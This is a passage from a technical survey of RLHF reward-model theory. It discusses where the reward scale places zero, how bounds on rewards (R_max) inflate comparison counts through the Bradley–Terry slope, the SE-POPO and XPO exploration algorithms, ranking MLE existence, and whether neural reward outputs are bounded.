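The constant can also increase the number of comparisons their analysis requires. They enlarge the reward class to include r + c for every c between −H and 0, and the number of comparisons grows with the eluder dimension of this larger class. For linear rewards with d features, this dimension is still at most about d, up to logarithmic factors. For a general class, their upper bound on it is of order H·D^1.5/ε, where D is the eluder dimension of the original class at accuracy ε/2.

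DPO fixes the additive constant differently. Its implicit reward is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and because the probabilities under π sum to one, the average of e^(r/β) under π_ref must equal 1. If the two responses are equally likely under π_ref and β = 1, rewards of (0, 1) become (−0.62, 0.38). If the implicit reward had to be non-negative, π would have to give every response at least as much probability as π_ref does, which is possible only if the two policies are identical. A reward bound for DPO therefore has to allow both signs or apply to reward differences.

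The value gap is the same under all these conventions. Since each policy's probabilities sum to one, adding c(x) to the true reward raises both policies' values by c(x) and leaves their KL penalties unchanged. In the earlier example, the prompt's two responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref and rewards 0 and 2. With β = 1, the average reward is 0.90 under π⋆ and 0.20 under π_ref. If the rewards are 5 and 7, the averages are 5.90 and 5.20, and the difference is still 0.70. Wang and colleagues (2026) can therefore use the same sum of value gaps to judge learners that observe rewards and learners that see only comparisons, although only those that observe rewards could find out the level of the rewards.

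The choice of zero point for the reward can still affect how easily training finds the optimal policy. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, leaving out the normalising term for each prompt can make the policy gradient very noisy, and some earlier work reduced the noise by using the reward of a human-written completion as a baseline.

### Where the zero matters

A guarantee stated as a ratio depends on where the reward scale places zero. In the example above, π⋆ earns 4.5 times as much as π_ref when the rewards are 0 and 2, but only 1.13 times as much when they are 5 and 7. If the rewards are −1 and 1, π⋆ earns −0.10 and π_ref earns −0.80, so the ratio is 0.12 even though π⋆ is the better policy.

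Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove guarantees of this kind for a population whose members disagree. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares responses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a constant b multiplies the utility differences. The "distortion" of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

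(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

which is about 5 for b = 10. Now add 1 to every utility. All the comparison probabilities stay the same, but every policy's average utility now lies between 1 and 2, so no method can have a distortion above 2.

Gölz and colleagues also rely on non-negative utilities in their proofs of upper bounds. They bound each preference probability above and below by linear functions of the utilities, and these bounds fail if two alternatives have the same negative utility. They point out that assuming utilities between 0 and 1 is weaker than the usual assumptions in this literature, such as requiring each user's utilities to sum to one. But the ratio means what it appears to mean only if a utility of zero stands for a response that is worth nothing to the user, and no number of comparisons can test that.

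Averaging the scores of several reward models is harmless, because the constants average to a single function of the prompt, which cancels as before. If we take the minimum instead, the constants can change which response wins. Suppose model A scores two responses (0, 1) and model B scores them (1, 0). The minimum is (0, 0), a tie. If we add 1 to B's scores, the minimum becomes (0, 1) and the second response wins. If we add 1 to A's scores instead, it becomes (1, 0) and the first wins. All of these scores lie in [0, 2], so non-negativity and the upper bound don't determine the winner.

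*Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, raises this objection to both the minimum and the median. Its remedy is to add a small multiple of (r(x,y^w) + r(x,y^l))² to the training loss, which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. In the example, A's scores become (−0.5, 0.5) and B's become (0.5, −0.5), so the responses tie under the minimum. But if both models give the first response a score of zero, the minimum is (0, −1) and the first response wins. An anchor makes the minimum well defined, but the result still depends on the anchor. The same is true of a pessimistic learner that ranks policies by their lowest value over a set of candidate rewards.

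The spread of an ensemble's scores has a similar problem. If one model scores two responses 0 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 6, the models predict the same preference but differ by 5 on each response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, uses this spread to measure uncertainty, so its training loss includes a term that centres the scores around zero. One could also measure the spread of reward differences, since a constant added to all of a model's scores cancels. The centring terms in both papers allow negative rewards, which has no drawback.

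When zero marks the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses, non-negativity is a strong claim and usually a false one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labellers reject all the responses on offer and assign a reward of zero to that choice. A labeller then picks response i with probability

e^(r_i)/(1 + Σ_j e^(r_j)),

so r_i is the logarithm of the odds of choosing response i over rejection. If all rewards were non-negative, labellers shown any single response, including gibberish, would accept it at least half the time.

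Ordinary comparisons do not show whether a response is the best of several good ones or the least bad of several poor ones. This matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to every score does not change which response wins, but it affects whether the winner passes a threshold. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that best-of-N let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. When set to withhold responses below the threshold, their method reduced such failures by 70%.

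A developer can easily move this zero by accident, for example by resampling the data to balance the labels. Rho and Lee warn against this and give a formula for the resulting bias. If labellers reject everything half the time and a developer resamples the data so that rejections make up a fifth of it, the formula implies that every fitted reward rises by log 4, or about 1.4. A response with a true score of −1 would then score about 0.4 and pass.

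The sign can also matter when episodes can end early. If the reward model gives each response a single score, adding c(x) is harmless whatever the response's length. But if rewards accumulate step by step, adding c to each step adds c times the length to the total, so a positive c favours long episodes. The evidence comes from simulated control tasks, not language models. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, includes two tasks in which the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The agent should therefore keep going in the first and stop at once in the second, even though the rewards differ only by a constant.

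Many implementations of imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert, incorrectly set all rewards after an episode ends to zero. If the learned rewards are all negative, the agent then tends to end episodes early, and if they are all positive, it tends to prolong them, whatever the expert did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which an imitation learner with an always-negative reward failed to learn its task when episodes could end in several ways. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning an explicit reward for the state after an episode ends.

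This also suggests a safe way to shift per-step rewards. If an episode can last at most H steps, one can add c at each step and keep adding it after the episode ends, up to step H, so that every total rises by cH. Wang and colleagues (2023) give every episode exactly H steps, so their per-step range of 0 to 1 is harmless in this respect.

The same problem can arise when a language model's trainer gives zero reward to any response that reaches a length limit. Suppose that a complete response and a cut-off one are equally likely under π_ref, and β = 1. If the reward model scores the complete response 1, the optimal policy gives it 73% of the time. If we subtract 2 from all the reward model's scores, the complete response gets −1, the cut-off one still gets 0, and that probability drops to 27%. Non-negative scores ensure that a cut-off response never earns more than a complete one. The trainer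 may well want that, but the sign of the scores is then part of the training objective, and comparisons between complete responses can't determine it. If the trainer instead sets the cut-off score at a fixed distance below the reward model's average score for the prompt, adding a constant to the reward model's scores again leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

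## What a reward bound says about preferences, and what it costs

Requiring rewards to be non-negative only fixes the position of zero, but an upper limit also assumes a limit on how strongly people prefer one response to another. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most R_max. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller then prefers one response to the other with probability at most σ(R_max), which is 73% when R_max = 1. A labeller comparing a correct proof with a page of random characters would have to choose the random characters at least 27% of the time.

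In this model, the scale of the rewards represents how certain labellers are. Multiplying every reward by 10 turns a 73% preference into a 99.995% one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) relies on this in experiments with simulated labellers, and treats noise-free preferences as the limit of noisy ones when the reward function is scaled up.

The ceiling also determines the slope constant κ. The slope of σ at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so if the ceiling is p, κ = 1/(p(1 − p)). For large R_max this is close to 1/(1 − p), the average number of times a labeller compares the best response with the worst until they prefer the worst.

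| R_max | Ceiling σ(R_max) | κ | Comparisons, printed bound | Comparisons, repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 520 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 1,800 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 22 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 9,800 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 6.0 × 10²² | 9.7 × 10⁹ |

The last two columns concern the cost, discussed below. Several recent papers use the reward bound in the top row. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, and Wang and colleagues (2026) both combine the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, so their Bradley–Terry results exclude any preference stronger than 73%. Both papers also treat a general preference model, in which the probability that one response beats another can be any number from 0 to 1. The 73% ceiling does not apply to that model.

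Rescaling the rewards does not get around this, because σ has a fixed scale. If rewards run from 0 to 5 and we divide them by 5, the preference probability in terms of the new rewards is σ(5(r − r')), which a theorem about σ(r − r') doesn't cover, and the KL weight changes from β to β/5. When R_max is 1, κ is also small enough to be absorbed into the constant of an order-of-magnitude bound, so the bound doesn't show how fast κ grows with R_max.

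Reward differences add up, so a small R_max is more restrictive than it seems. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, which requires R_max to be at least 2. Twelve successive preferences of 60% add up to a difference of 4.9, or a 99.2% preference for the first item over the last. The range of rewards can therefore be wide even if labellers are unsure about every pair they see.

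### The cost in comparisons

The printed bound in the table is Theorem 5.5 of Aminian and colleagues, which has a factor of 128·e^(4R_max)·R_max². The repaired bound replaces that factor with κ². Both columns give the number of comparisons at which the bound on the regularised gap falls to 1, with β = C = 1 and log(|R|/δ) = 20, which corresponds to a class of about 24 million functions and δ = 0.05. Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 200 million under the printed bound and by about 900 under the repaired one.

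Even the first row makes the theorem look more useful than it is. The error e = r⋆ − r̂ lies between −R_max and R_max, so its variance under any policy is at most R_max². By the exact identity from the proof, the regularised gap is therefore at most R_max²/β without any data. At R_max = 1 and β = 1 this limit is already 1, so the 140,000 comparisons guarantee nothing new. A gap of 0.1 requires ten times as many. At R_max = 5 the limit without data is 25, and the theorem as printed requires 3.1 × 10¹³ comparisons to reduce it to 1.

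Setting C = 1 is also generous, because it means no policy in the proof gives any response more probability than π_ref does. With the general limit C = e^(R_max/β), the repaired requirement at R_max = 5 and β = 1 rises from 450,000 to about 67 million.

These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be far lower. Still, they suggest that a theorem of this kind is informative for R_max up to perhaps 5 with the repaired bound, and hardly beyond 1 with the printed one.

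### How strong are real preferences?

The natural way to test a proposed R_max is to measure how often labellers agree. If two labellers judge the same pair independently, and each prefers the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With R_max = 1, this is at most 61% for every pair, so average agreement above 61% would rule out that bound, at least if all labellers share the same reward function.

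Moderate agreement points to moderate reward differences between typical responses. If labellers agreed on three pairs in four and all pairs were equally hard, p would be 0.85 and the reward difference about 1.8. But the average would be the same if half the pairs were obvious and the other half were coin flips. We can therefore infer little from the average about the largest difference, which R_max has to cover over all prompts and all pairs of responses, including a correct answer paired with a wrong one and a wrong answer paired with gibberish.

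In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) think that near-certain preferences are common in applications of language models, though they don't measure how common. They give questions with a unique correct solution as an example. The example is persuasive because a labeller choosing between the answers 12 and 13 to an arithmetic question would be careless to prefer the wrong one 5% of the time, and even that error rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 3.

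Random labelling errors limit the observed preference probabilities but not the underlying rewards, so a proof cannot use them to justify a small R_max. Suppose a labeller clicks at random on 2% of pairs and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. No observed preference probability can then exceed 99%, but the reward differences are as large as before and harder to estimate. For example, reward differences of 9 and 10 give preference probabilities that differ by 0.00008. Without random clicks, that gap equals one standard error after about 14,000 comparisons. With them, it takes about 1.7 million, because the rare losses by the higher-reward response, which carry the information, are hard to distinguish from random clicks.

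A reward range of 1 is hard to defend as a description of people's preferences, but a range of 5 is plausible for many tasks. For tasks with right and wrong answers, any fixed range looks somewhat arbitrary.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues (2023) considered the extreme case, in which y beats y' every time. The difference r(x,y) − r(x,y') then has to go to infinity, as described in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), because σ(z) is below 1 for every finite z.

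The KL penalty then stops working. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of y against y' by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward difference. Suppose π_ref gives y 1% of the time and y' otherwise. With Δ = 5, the policy gives y 60% of the time if β = 1 but only 2.7% if β = 5, so a developer can hold the policy back by raising β. With an infinite Δ, the policy gives y 100% of the time whatever β is. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the same objection to DPO: when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, it overfits the comparisons and ignores the KL term. (Fitted rewards can also diverge when the true ones are finite, simply because the dataset is small.)

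The bound on rewards excludes this case. It keeps the policy's probability ratios below e^(R_max/β), so β always has some effect. Azar and colleagues avoid the problem differently, with identity policy optimisation (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the IPO objective as the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy μ, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. The win probability replaces the reward and always lies between 0 and 1.

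In the example, let μ produce y and y' equally often, and count a tie as half a win. Then y wins 75% of the time against a response drawn from μ, and y' wins 25%. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of y by e^(0.5/τ). If y starts at a probability of 1%, it rises to 1.6% with τ = 1 and to 60% with τ = 0.1. The penalty again limits how far the policy moves, even though the preference is certain.

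The drawback of this change is that IPO no longer maximises the Bradley–Terry reward, and it treats a response that wins 99.9% of its comparisons as hardly better than one that wins 99%. *Preference as Reward* also criticises the loss that IPO uses in practice. This loss controls the ratio π(y|x)/π(y'|x) for the pairs in the data, but both probabilities can still drift far from those under π_ref while their ratio stays the same.

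### Two exponential costs in online learning

The bounds so far apply to a fixed dataset. A learner that collects comparisons as it trains might avoid the exponential factor by choosing its pairs well. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) studies this setting with total rewards between 0 and R_max. Its algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus to online DPO that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses.

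They first prove that such encouragement is necessary. Even with only two responses, for any β below about 0.087 there is a reference policy for which online DPO without a bonus has, with constant probability, a regularised gap of at least 1/8 in every round up to ½·e^(1/(8β)), or about 130,000 rounds for β = 0.01. The cause is poor coverage. The reference policy hardly ever gives the better response, so the learner doesn't see it.

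This exponential factor is in 1/β and is unrelated to the flattening of σ. XPO's bonus removes it, but its bound still grows exponentially with R_max. According to Chen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues conjectured that the exponential dependence on R_max might be unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues trace it to the choice of which responses to compare. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 9 and 0, and the learner must determine which of the first two is better. If it compares each of them with the third, the first loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 8,100. After 100,000 comparisons of each, the expected numbers of losses are 4.5 and 12.3, a difference that is suggestive but not conclusive. If the learner compares the first two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are enough to identify it.

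A fixed dataset that contains only comparisons with the weak response holds very little information about the two good responses. For such data, the exponential dependence on the reward bound comes from the labels rather than from a particular proof, so no estimator can avoid it.

XPO has the same problem, because it draws one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. As the policy improves, it wins nearly all its comparisons and learns little from them. Wu, Yang and colleagues also draw the second response from π_ref, but this is harmless in their setting because they assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the two responses' rewards can differ by at most 1. The problem arises only with larger reward ranges, which their assumption excludes.

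### Replacing the opponent as the policy improves

Chen and colleagues refute the conjecture with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which replaces its opponent at intervals. The analysis rests on their Lemma 4.1. Let y⋆ be the best response to a prompt, y the response under evaluation and y' the opponent's. If r⋆(x,y) − r⋆(x,y') ≤ 1, then

r⋆(x,y⋆) − r⋆(x,y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y⋆ beats y') − P(y beats y')].

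The reward lost by giving the response y is thus at most 20·R_max times the difference in win probability, whereas the usual argument gives a factor of order e^(R_max) instead of 20·R_max.

The proof has three cases. Since y is at most 1 better than y', it beats y' with probability at most σ(1), which is below 3/4. If y⋆ beats y' with probability above 4/5, the two win probabilities differ by at least 1/20, and the inequality holds because no reward difference exceeds R_max. The same argument works if y beats y' with probability below 9/20, because y⋆, as the best response, beats y' at least half the time. In the remaining case, the rewards of y⋆ and y both differ from that of y' by between −1/2 and 3/2. The slope of σ on that interval is at least 0.149, so the reward gap between y⋆ and y is at most 7 times the difference in their win probabilities.

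The lemma requires an opponent nearly as good as the policy, and none is available at the start, so SE-POPO builds one in stages. Within each stage the opponent stays fixed, and the subroutine POPO searches for a policy that beats it about as often as the best policy would. POPO's bonus favors candidates with a high predicted win rate rather than a high predicted reward, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the slope of σ.

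Suppose the opponent's response still has a much lower reward than the best one. The best policy then beats the opponent almost always, so POPO's policy must beat the opponent much more than half the time. This is possible only if POPO's policy has a higher reward than the opponent by some constant amount. POPO's policy then becomes the next opponent. After about R_max stages, the opponent's reward is within 1 of the best response's reward on most prompts, and the lemma applies.

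The power of R_max in the final bound comes from counting the errors. If each stage uses T comparisons, the win-rate error is of order √(d·log(|R|/δ)/T), up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the preference model. The lemma multiplies this by R_max. The errors of R_max stages add up, which gives R_max² as the factor in the probability that the final opponent is still too weak. When it is, the loss can be as large as R_max, so the total error carries R_max³. Pushing it below ε takes T of order d·R_max⁶·log(|R|/δ)/ε², and R_max stages bring the number of comparisons to

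d·R_max⁷·log(|R|/δ)/ε².

For R_max = 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10⁷, while κ² is 4.9 × 10⁸. For R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is the larger of the two, at 78,000 against 23,000. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two factors multiply different expressions with different constants, but the polynomial factor seems to help where preferences stronger than about 99.9% occur. It helps little in the range that most of the theory assumes.

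The printed theorem for POPO mistakenly sets the bonus weight to ½·√(d·log(T/d)/(T·log(|R|/δ))), which would make the first term of the error grow like T^1.5. The reciprocal of that weight balances the terms and gives the stated √T rate, so the result holds with this correction.

Chen and colleagues assume that the preference probability itself is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Under Bradley–Terry, that probability is σ of a reward difference, so a reward that is linear in a few features can require a much larger d. An appendix replaces d with a more general coefficient similar to the eluder dimension. In both versions, R_max appears outside the coefficient, and the dependence on R_max is polynomial only if the coefficient doesn't itself grow exponentially with R_max. The theorem also requires new labels throughout training and a finite class that contains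 the true reward.

The guarantee covers only true reward, and it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. It can't extend to the regularised gap at every β. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under π_ref, and the better one's reward is higher by either 10 or 20. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time if the lead is 10 and 88% if it is 20. But the better response loses only once in 22,000 comparisons if the lead is 10, and once in about 500 million if it is 20. In either case, the chance that it wins all of the first 5,000 comparisons is at least about 80%. A policy chosen on that evidence has a regularised gap of nearly 0.2 in at least one of the cases. Comparing the better response with a different opponent isn't possible, because there are only two responses.

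If we scale this example up, with β = R_max/2 and possible leads of R_max/2 and R_max, the number of comparisons needed grows at least like e^(R_max/2). So for the regularised objective with a strong penalty, some exponential growth in R_max is unavoidable even online. The example doesn't show this for a weak penalty, because at β = 0.1 the optimal policy almost always gives the better response, whether that response leads by 10 or by 20.

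### The experiments

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each of SE-POPO, XPO and iterative DPO, using a fixed reward model as the labeller. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the final win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% respectively. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different judge, the length-controlled win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%.

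SE-POPO scores higher each time, but the margins are small, and the comparison on AlpacaEval 2 is not quite fair to DPO. Chen and colleagues chose the bonus strength for SE-POPO and XPO by performance on AlpacaEval, while DPO has no bonus to tune. The version of SE-POPO they trained also differs from the one in the theorem. It drops part of the bonus, because sampling fresh responses was too slow, and it draws both responses from the latest policy instead of holding an opponent fixed for a stage. Most importantly, they didn't vary the reward scale, so the experiments don't test whether the number of samples needed grows polynomially or exponentially with R_max.

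An ablation closer to the theory compared two runs of iterative DPO, one with both responses from the latest policy and the other with one of the two from the initial model. After three rounds, the win rates against the initial model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%. However, the paper reports that the distribution of rewards kept improving in the first run and barely moved in the second. One would expect this if a weak opponent stops being informative once the policy beats it nine times in ten.

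The table of average rewards contradicts this, since it lists −0.02 for the run with the weak opponent and −2.63 for the other. But the main results list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, the ablation is the paper's best evidence for the choice of opponent, though it comes from one model and one reward model.

### What a fixed dataset allows

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in ranking, where a fixed set of d items, such as players in a tournament, takes the place of responses. Each item has a score, which corresponds to the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Shah and colleagues (2016) bounded the error of the estimated scores for an arbitrary choice of which pairs to compare. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, explain that these bounds and the matching lower bounds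 depend on the graph whose edges are the compared pairs. They also note that Shah and colleagues assume a known limit B on the absolute value of every score, analogous to a known R_max, and search only within it.

Bong and Rinaldo remove the limit. Their main tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby scores. The matrix's entry for each compared pair is the share of comparisons made between that pair times the slope of σ at the pair's true score difference. The slope constant is thus replaced by a separate slope for each pair, so a large difference harms the estimate only where the design relies on that pair.

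If eleven items have scores 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and we compare only neighbours, every compared pair differs by 1. If we instead compare every item with the worst one, the best item is compared only with an item 10 below it. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix measures how much information the comparisons give about the combination of scores that is hardest to estimate. It is about 0.0016 in the first design and at most 0.000005 in the second. The range of scores is 10 in both designs, but this eigenvalue is over 300 times as large when we compare neighbours. SE-POPO uses the same fact by moving to progressively stronger opponents.

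Without a limit on the scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. For example, if one item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit. Bong and Rinaldo prove that the estimate exists with probability at least 1 − 2/√d if that smallest eigenvalue is at least 2·log(d)/n. When every pair meets equally often, about κ·d·log d comparisons are enough, where κ is evaluated at the full range of scores. For d = 100 items, that is about 14 comparisons per pair at a range of 5 and about 2,000 at a range of 10. The requirement is proportional to κ, not κ², but it guarantees only that the estimate exists, not that it is accurate.

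Accuracy is harder to bound because the likelihood becomes nearly flat when scores are far apart. They therefore measure the error on a scale that behaves like the ordinary difference near zero and like its square root far away, which keeps the loss curved. The constant in their bound depends on the differences between compared items, whereas Shah and colleagues' bounds depend on the limit for all items. In the eleven-item example where only neighbours are compared, this constant is about 5, instead of the 22,000 that the full range would give.

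None of this transfers directly to language models, since each item needs its own comparisons and a reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen. But the lesson about opponents also applies to RLHF with a fixed dataset, provided that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, as in the standard set-up. If a policy picks the response ŷ with the highest fitted reward for each prompt, the fitted model gives the truly best response y⋆ at most a 50% chance of beating ŷ. If the true reward of y⋆ is higher by Δ, its true chance is σ(Δ), so the model's error in the preference probability is at least σ(Δ) − ½. For R_max ≥ 1, this error is at least Δ/(5R_max), because σ is concave above zero.

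Suppose that π_ref gives each of these two responses a probability of at least 1/C. Changing from pairs drawn from π_ref to the pair (y⋆, ŷ) then costs at most a factor of C² in the mean squared error, and the Hellinger bound from the proof section limits the average loss of true reward to

5·R_max·C·√(2·log(|R|/δ)/n).

The direct argument removes the exponential factor. The argument through κ, applied to the same policy, gives a bound of 2κ·√(C·log(|R|/δ)/n), which has a smaller power of C. For C = 10 and log(|R|/δ) = 20, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 at R_max = 10 takes 10⁷ comparisons by the direct argument and 3.9 × 10¹¹ by the argument through κ. At R_max = 1, the direct argument gives the larger count, 100,000 compared with 21,000.

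The bound's main weakness is C, which has to cover the top-scoring response of every candidate reward function because the data could select any of them. A complete response from a language model usually has a minute probability under π_ref, which makes C very large, and the bound depends on C squared. The bound also applies only to the policy that always gives the top-scoring response. A KL-penalised policy depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their signs, and the example with leads of 10 and 20 shows that estimating those sizes may take an impractical number of labels.

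## Whether neural reward models have bounded outputs

The scores of one trained neural reward model nearly always have a limit. This does little to answer two other questions that arise in applying a theorem that contains R_max: whether a single limit covers every network that training might have produced, and whether that limit is small enough for the theorem to be informative.

### The scores of one trained network

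A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design, in which a small linear head turns the network's final hidden state into a single number but does not restrict that number to a fixed range.

In most current language models, however, a normalisation layer comes just before the head. It divides the hidden state, a vector of d numbers, by its root-mean-square size, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Some versions subtract the mean first. Write u for the vector after the division, g for the gains and w for the head's weights. Then

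r(x,y) = Σ_i w_i·g_i·u_i(x,y), with Σ_i u_i(x,y)² ≤ d,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|r(x,y)| ≤ ‖w‖·√d·max_i |g_i|.

This holds for every prompt and response, including gibberish. A bias in the head, or a learned offset in the normalisation layer, adds the same constant to every score, so it cancels in reward differences.

With d = 4,096, ‖w‖ = 1 and a largest gain of 2, all scores lie between −128 and 128. Applying the theorems would then require R_max = 256, which makes the slope constant κ about 10¹¹¹. The bound is this loose because it covers the case where a hidden state points exactly along the head's weights. If all gains were 1 and hidden states pointed in random directions, scores would have a standard deviation of ‖w‖, and the bound would lie √d = 64 standard deviations from the mean. Hidden states in a trained network aren't random, but there is no obvious reason for their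 scores to come anywhere near the bound.

An even simpler argument for boundedness is that a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window can receive only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum. A 32-bit floating-point score also cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the finite-input argument in a footnote. It adds that a distribution over a finite set can still be heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to that point.

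For very short responses, one can find the exact range of a reward model's outputs on a prompt by scoring every possible response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in the vocabulary as a complete response. This takes about 128,000 evaluations for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Two-token responses would take about 16 billion evaluations with the Llama vocabulary.

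### One limit for every candidate

The proofs need a single R_max that holds for every reward function in the class, not only for the trained network. If the head's weights can take any value, no such R_max exists, because whenever the class contains a reward function r, it also contains 2r, 10r and 1,000r, and the limit on scores grows in proportion.

This would matter less if training never favoured large scores, but it often does. Suppose a network scores the preferred response above the rejected one in every training pair, with margins m_1, …, m_n that are all positive. Multiplying the head's weights by c changes the average loss to

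(1/n)·Σ_i log(1 + e^(−c·m_i)),

which keeps falling as c grows and never reaches its lower limit of zero. If every margin is 1, the loss is 0.31 at c = 1, 0.0067 at c = 5 and 0.000045 at c = 10. The likelihood has no maximiser, and the fitted rewards that the theory analyses don't exist.

When each response has its own free score and the sum of the scores is fixed, the likelihood has a unique, finite maximiser if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Equivalently, however the responses are split into two non-empty groups, some response in the first group must have beaten some response in the second. Bong and Rinaldo credit this condition to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957).

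To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no item in group B has ever beaten an item in group A. Raising all the scores in A by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons within each group but makes every observed win of A over B more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as the scores in A increase. If the groups never met, the likelihood stays flat and the solution isn't unique. For example, suppose that among three responses, the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. These comparisons satisfy the condition, and the fitted scores are equal. Without the third response's win, the scores diverge.

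Ordinary preference data fail this test. A typical dataset has two responses and one label per prompt, so the winning response has never lost. Asking a labeller to rank more responses does not help, because the top response in a ranking beats all the others by construction.

A neural network does not give each response a free score, of course. Sun and colleagues treat reward modelling as Bradley–Terry regression on embeddings, so that what the network learns from one pair affects its scores for others. For a linear head on fixed features φ, the counterpart of the graph condition concerns directions in weight space. The likelihood has no maximiser exactly when some vector v satisfies

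⟨v, φ(x_i, y_i^w) − φ(x_i, y_i^l)⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair i,

with strict inequality for at least one pair. Moving the weights along v then never makes an observed label less probable and makes at least one more probable. If every direction either ranks some pair wrongly or leaves all the differences unchanged, the loss has a finite minimum.

Contradictory labels on similar pairs can therefore limit how large the scores grow, provided the network cannot distinguish the pairs. If the features are in general position and the labels are random, a linear head on d features has a 50% chance of being able to order all of 2d pairs correctly. For 4,096 features that is 8,192 pairs, far fewer than most preference datasets contain. But developers normally train the whole network, whose billions of weights are more than enough to memorise the labels.

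Bounding the rewards in advance ensures that a maximum likelihood estimate exists even when the data are separable, as in Shah and colleagues' ranking analysis. The finite class in the theorems has the same effect, since a finite list always has a best-fitting member. When the data are separable, the bound determines the fitted rewards. If each response has a free score and appears in one pair with one label, maximum likelihood sets every fitted difference to exactly R_max, whatever the true difference was.

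### Early stopping, weight decay and repeated labels

Reward model training stops before the loss reaches zero. If a single weight s starts at 0 and the margin on every pair equals s, gradient descent with tiny steps increases s at the rate 1/(1 + e^s), so reaching s takes time e^s + s − 1. It takes about 150 units of time to reach a margin of 5 and 22,000 to reach 10. Stopping early therefore keeps scores moderate even though the loss has no minimiser.

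The training procedure can also supply the missing shared limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for one pass over about 33,000 pairs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and gradients clipped to a norm of 5. With those settings and one pair per step, plain gradient descent could move the weights at most 33,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 5, or about 0.8, in total. Every network this procedure can reach has a head and gains within that distance of their starting values, so the final-layer bound applies to all of them together. Adaptive optimisers, which are more common, need a different calculation, but they also can move the weights only a limited distance in a fixed number of steps.

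The proof assumed that r̂ maximises the likelihood, which an early-stopped network does not do. But the proof still works if the product of likelihood ratios for r̂ is at least 1, meaning that r̂ fits the training labels at least as well as the true reward does. When labels are noisy, the true reward fits them imperfectly, so a network that has begun to overfit meets this condition even if it is far from maximising the likelihood. A developer can't check the condition directly, since the true reward's training loss is unknown.

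Weight decay gives a limit that doesn't depend on when training stops. Suppose we add (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the average loss. A head of all zeros gives every pair a loss of log 2, so the best head must satisfy (λ/2)·‖w‖² ≤ log 2, or

‖w‖ ≤ √(2·log 2/λ).

For λ = 0.01, this bound on the norm of w is 11.8. With 4,096 dimensions and gains of 1, it limits scores to an absolute value of about 750, which is too loose to be useful. The penalty or some other rule must also limit the gains, because halving w and doubling the gains leaves every score unchanged.

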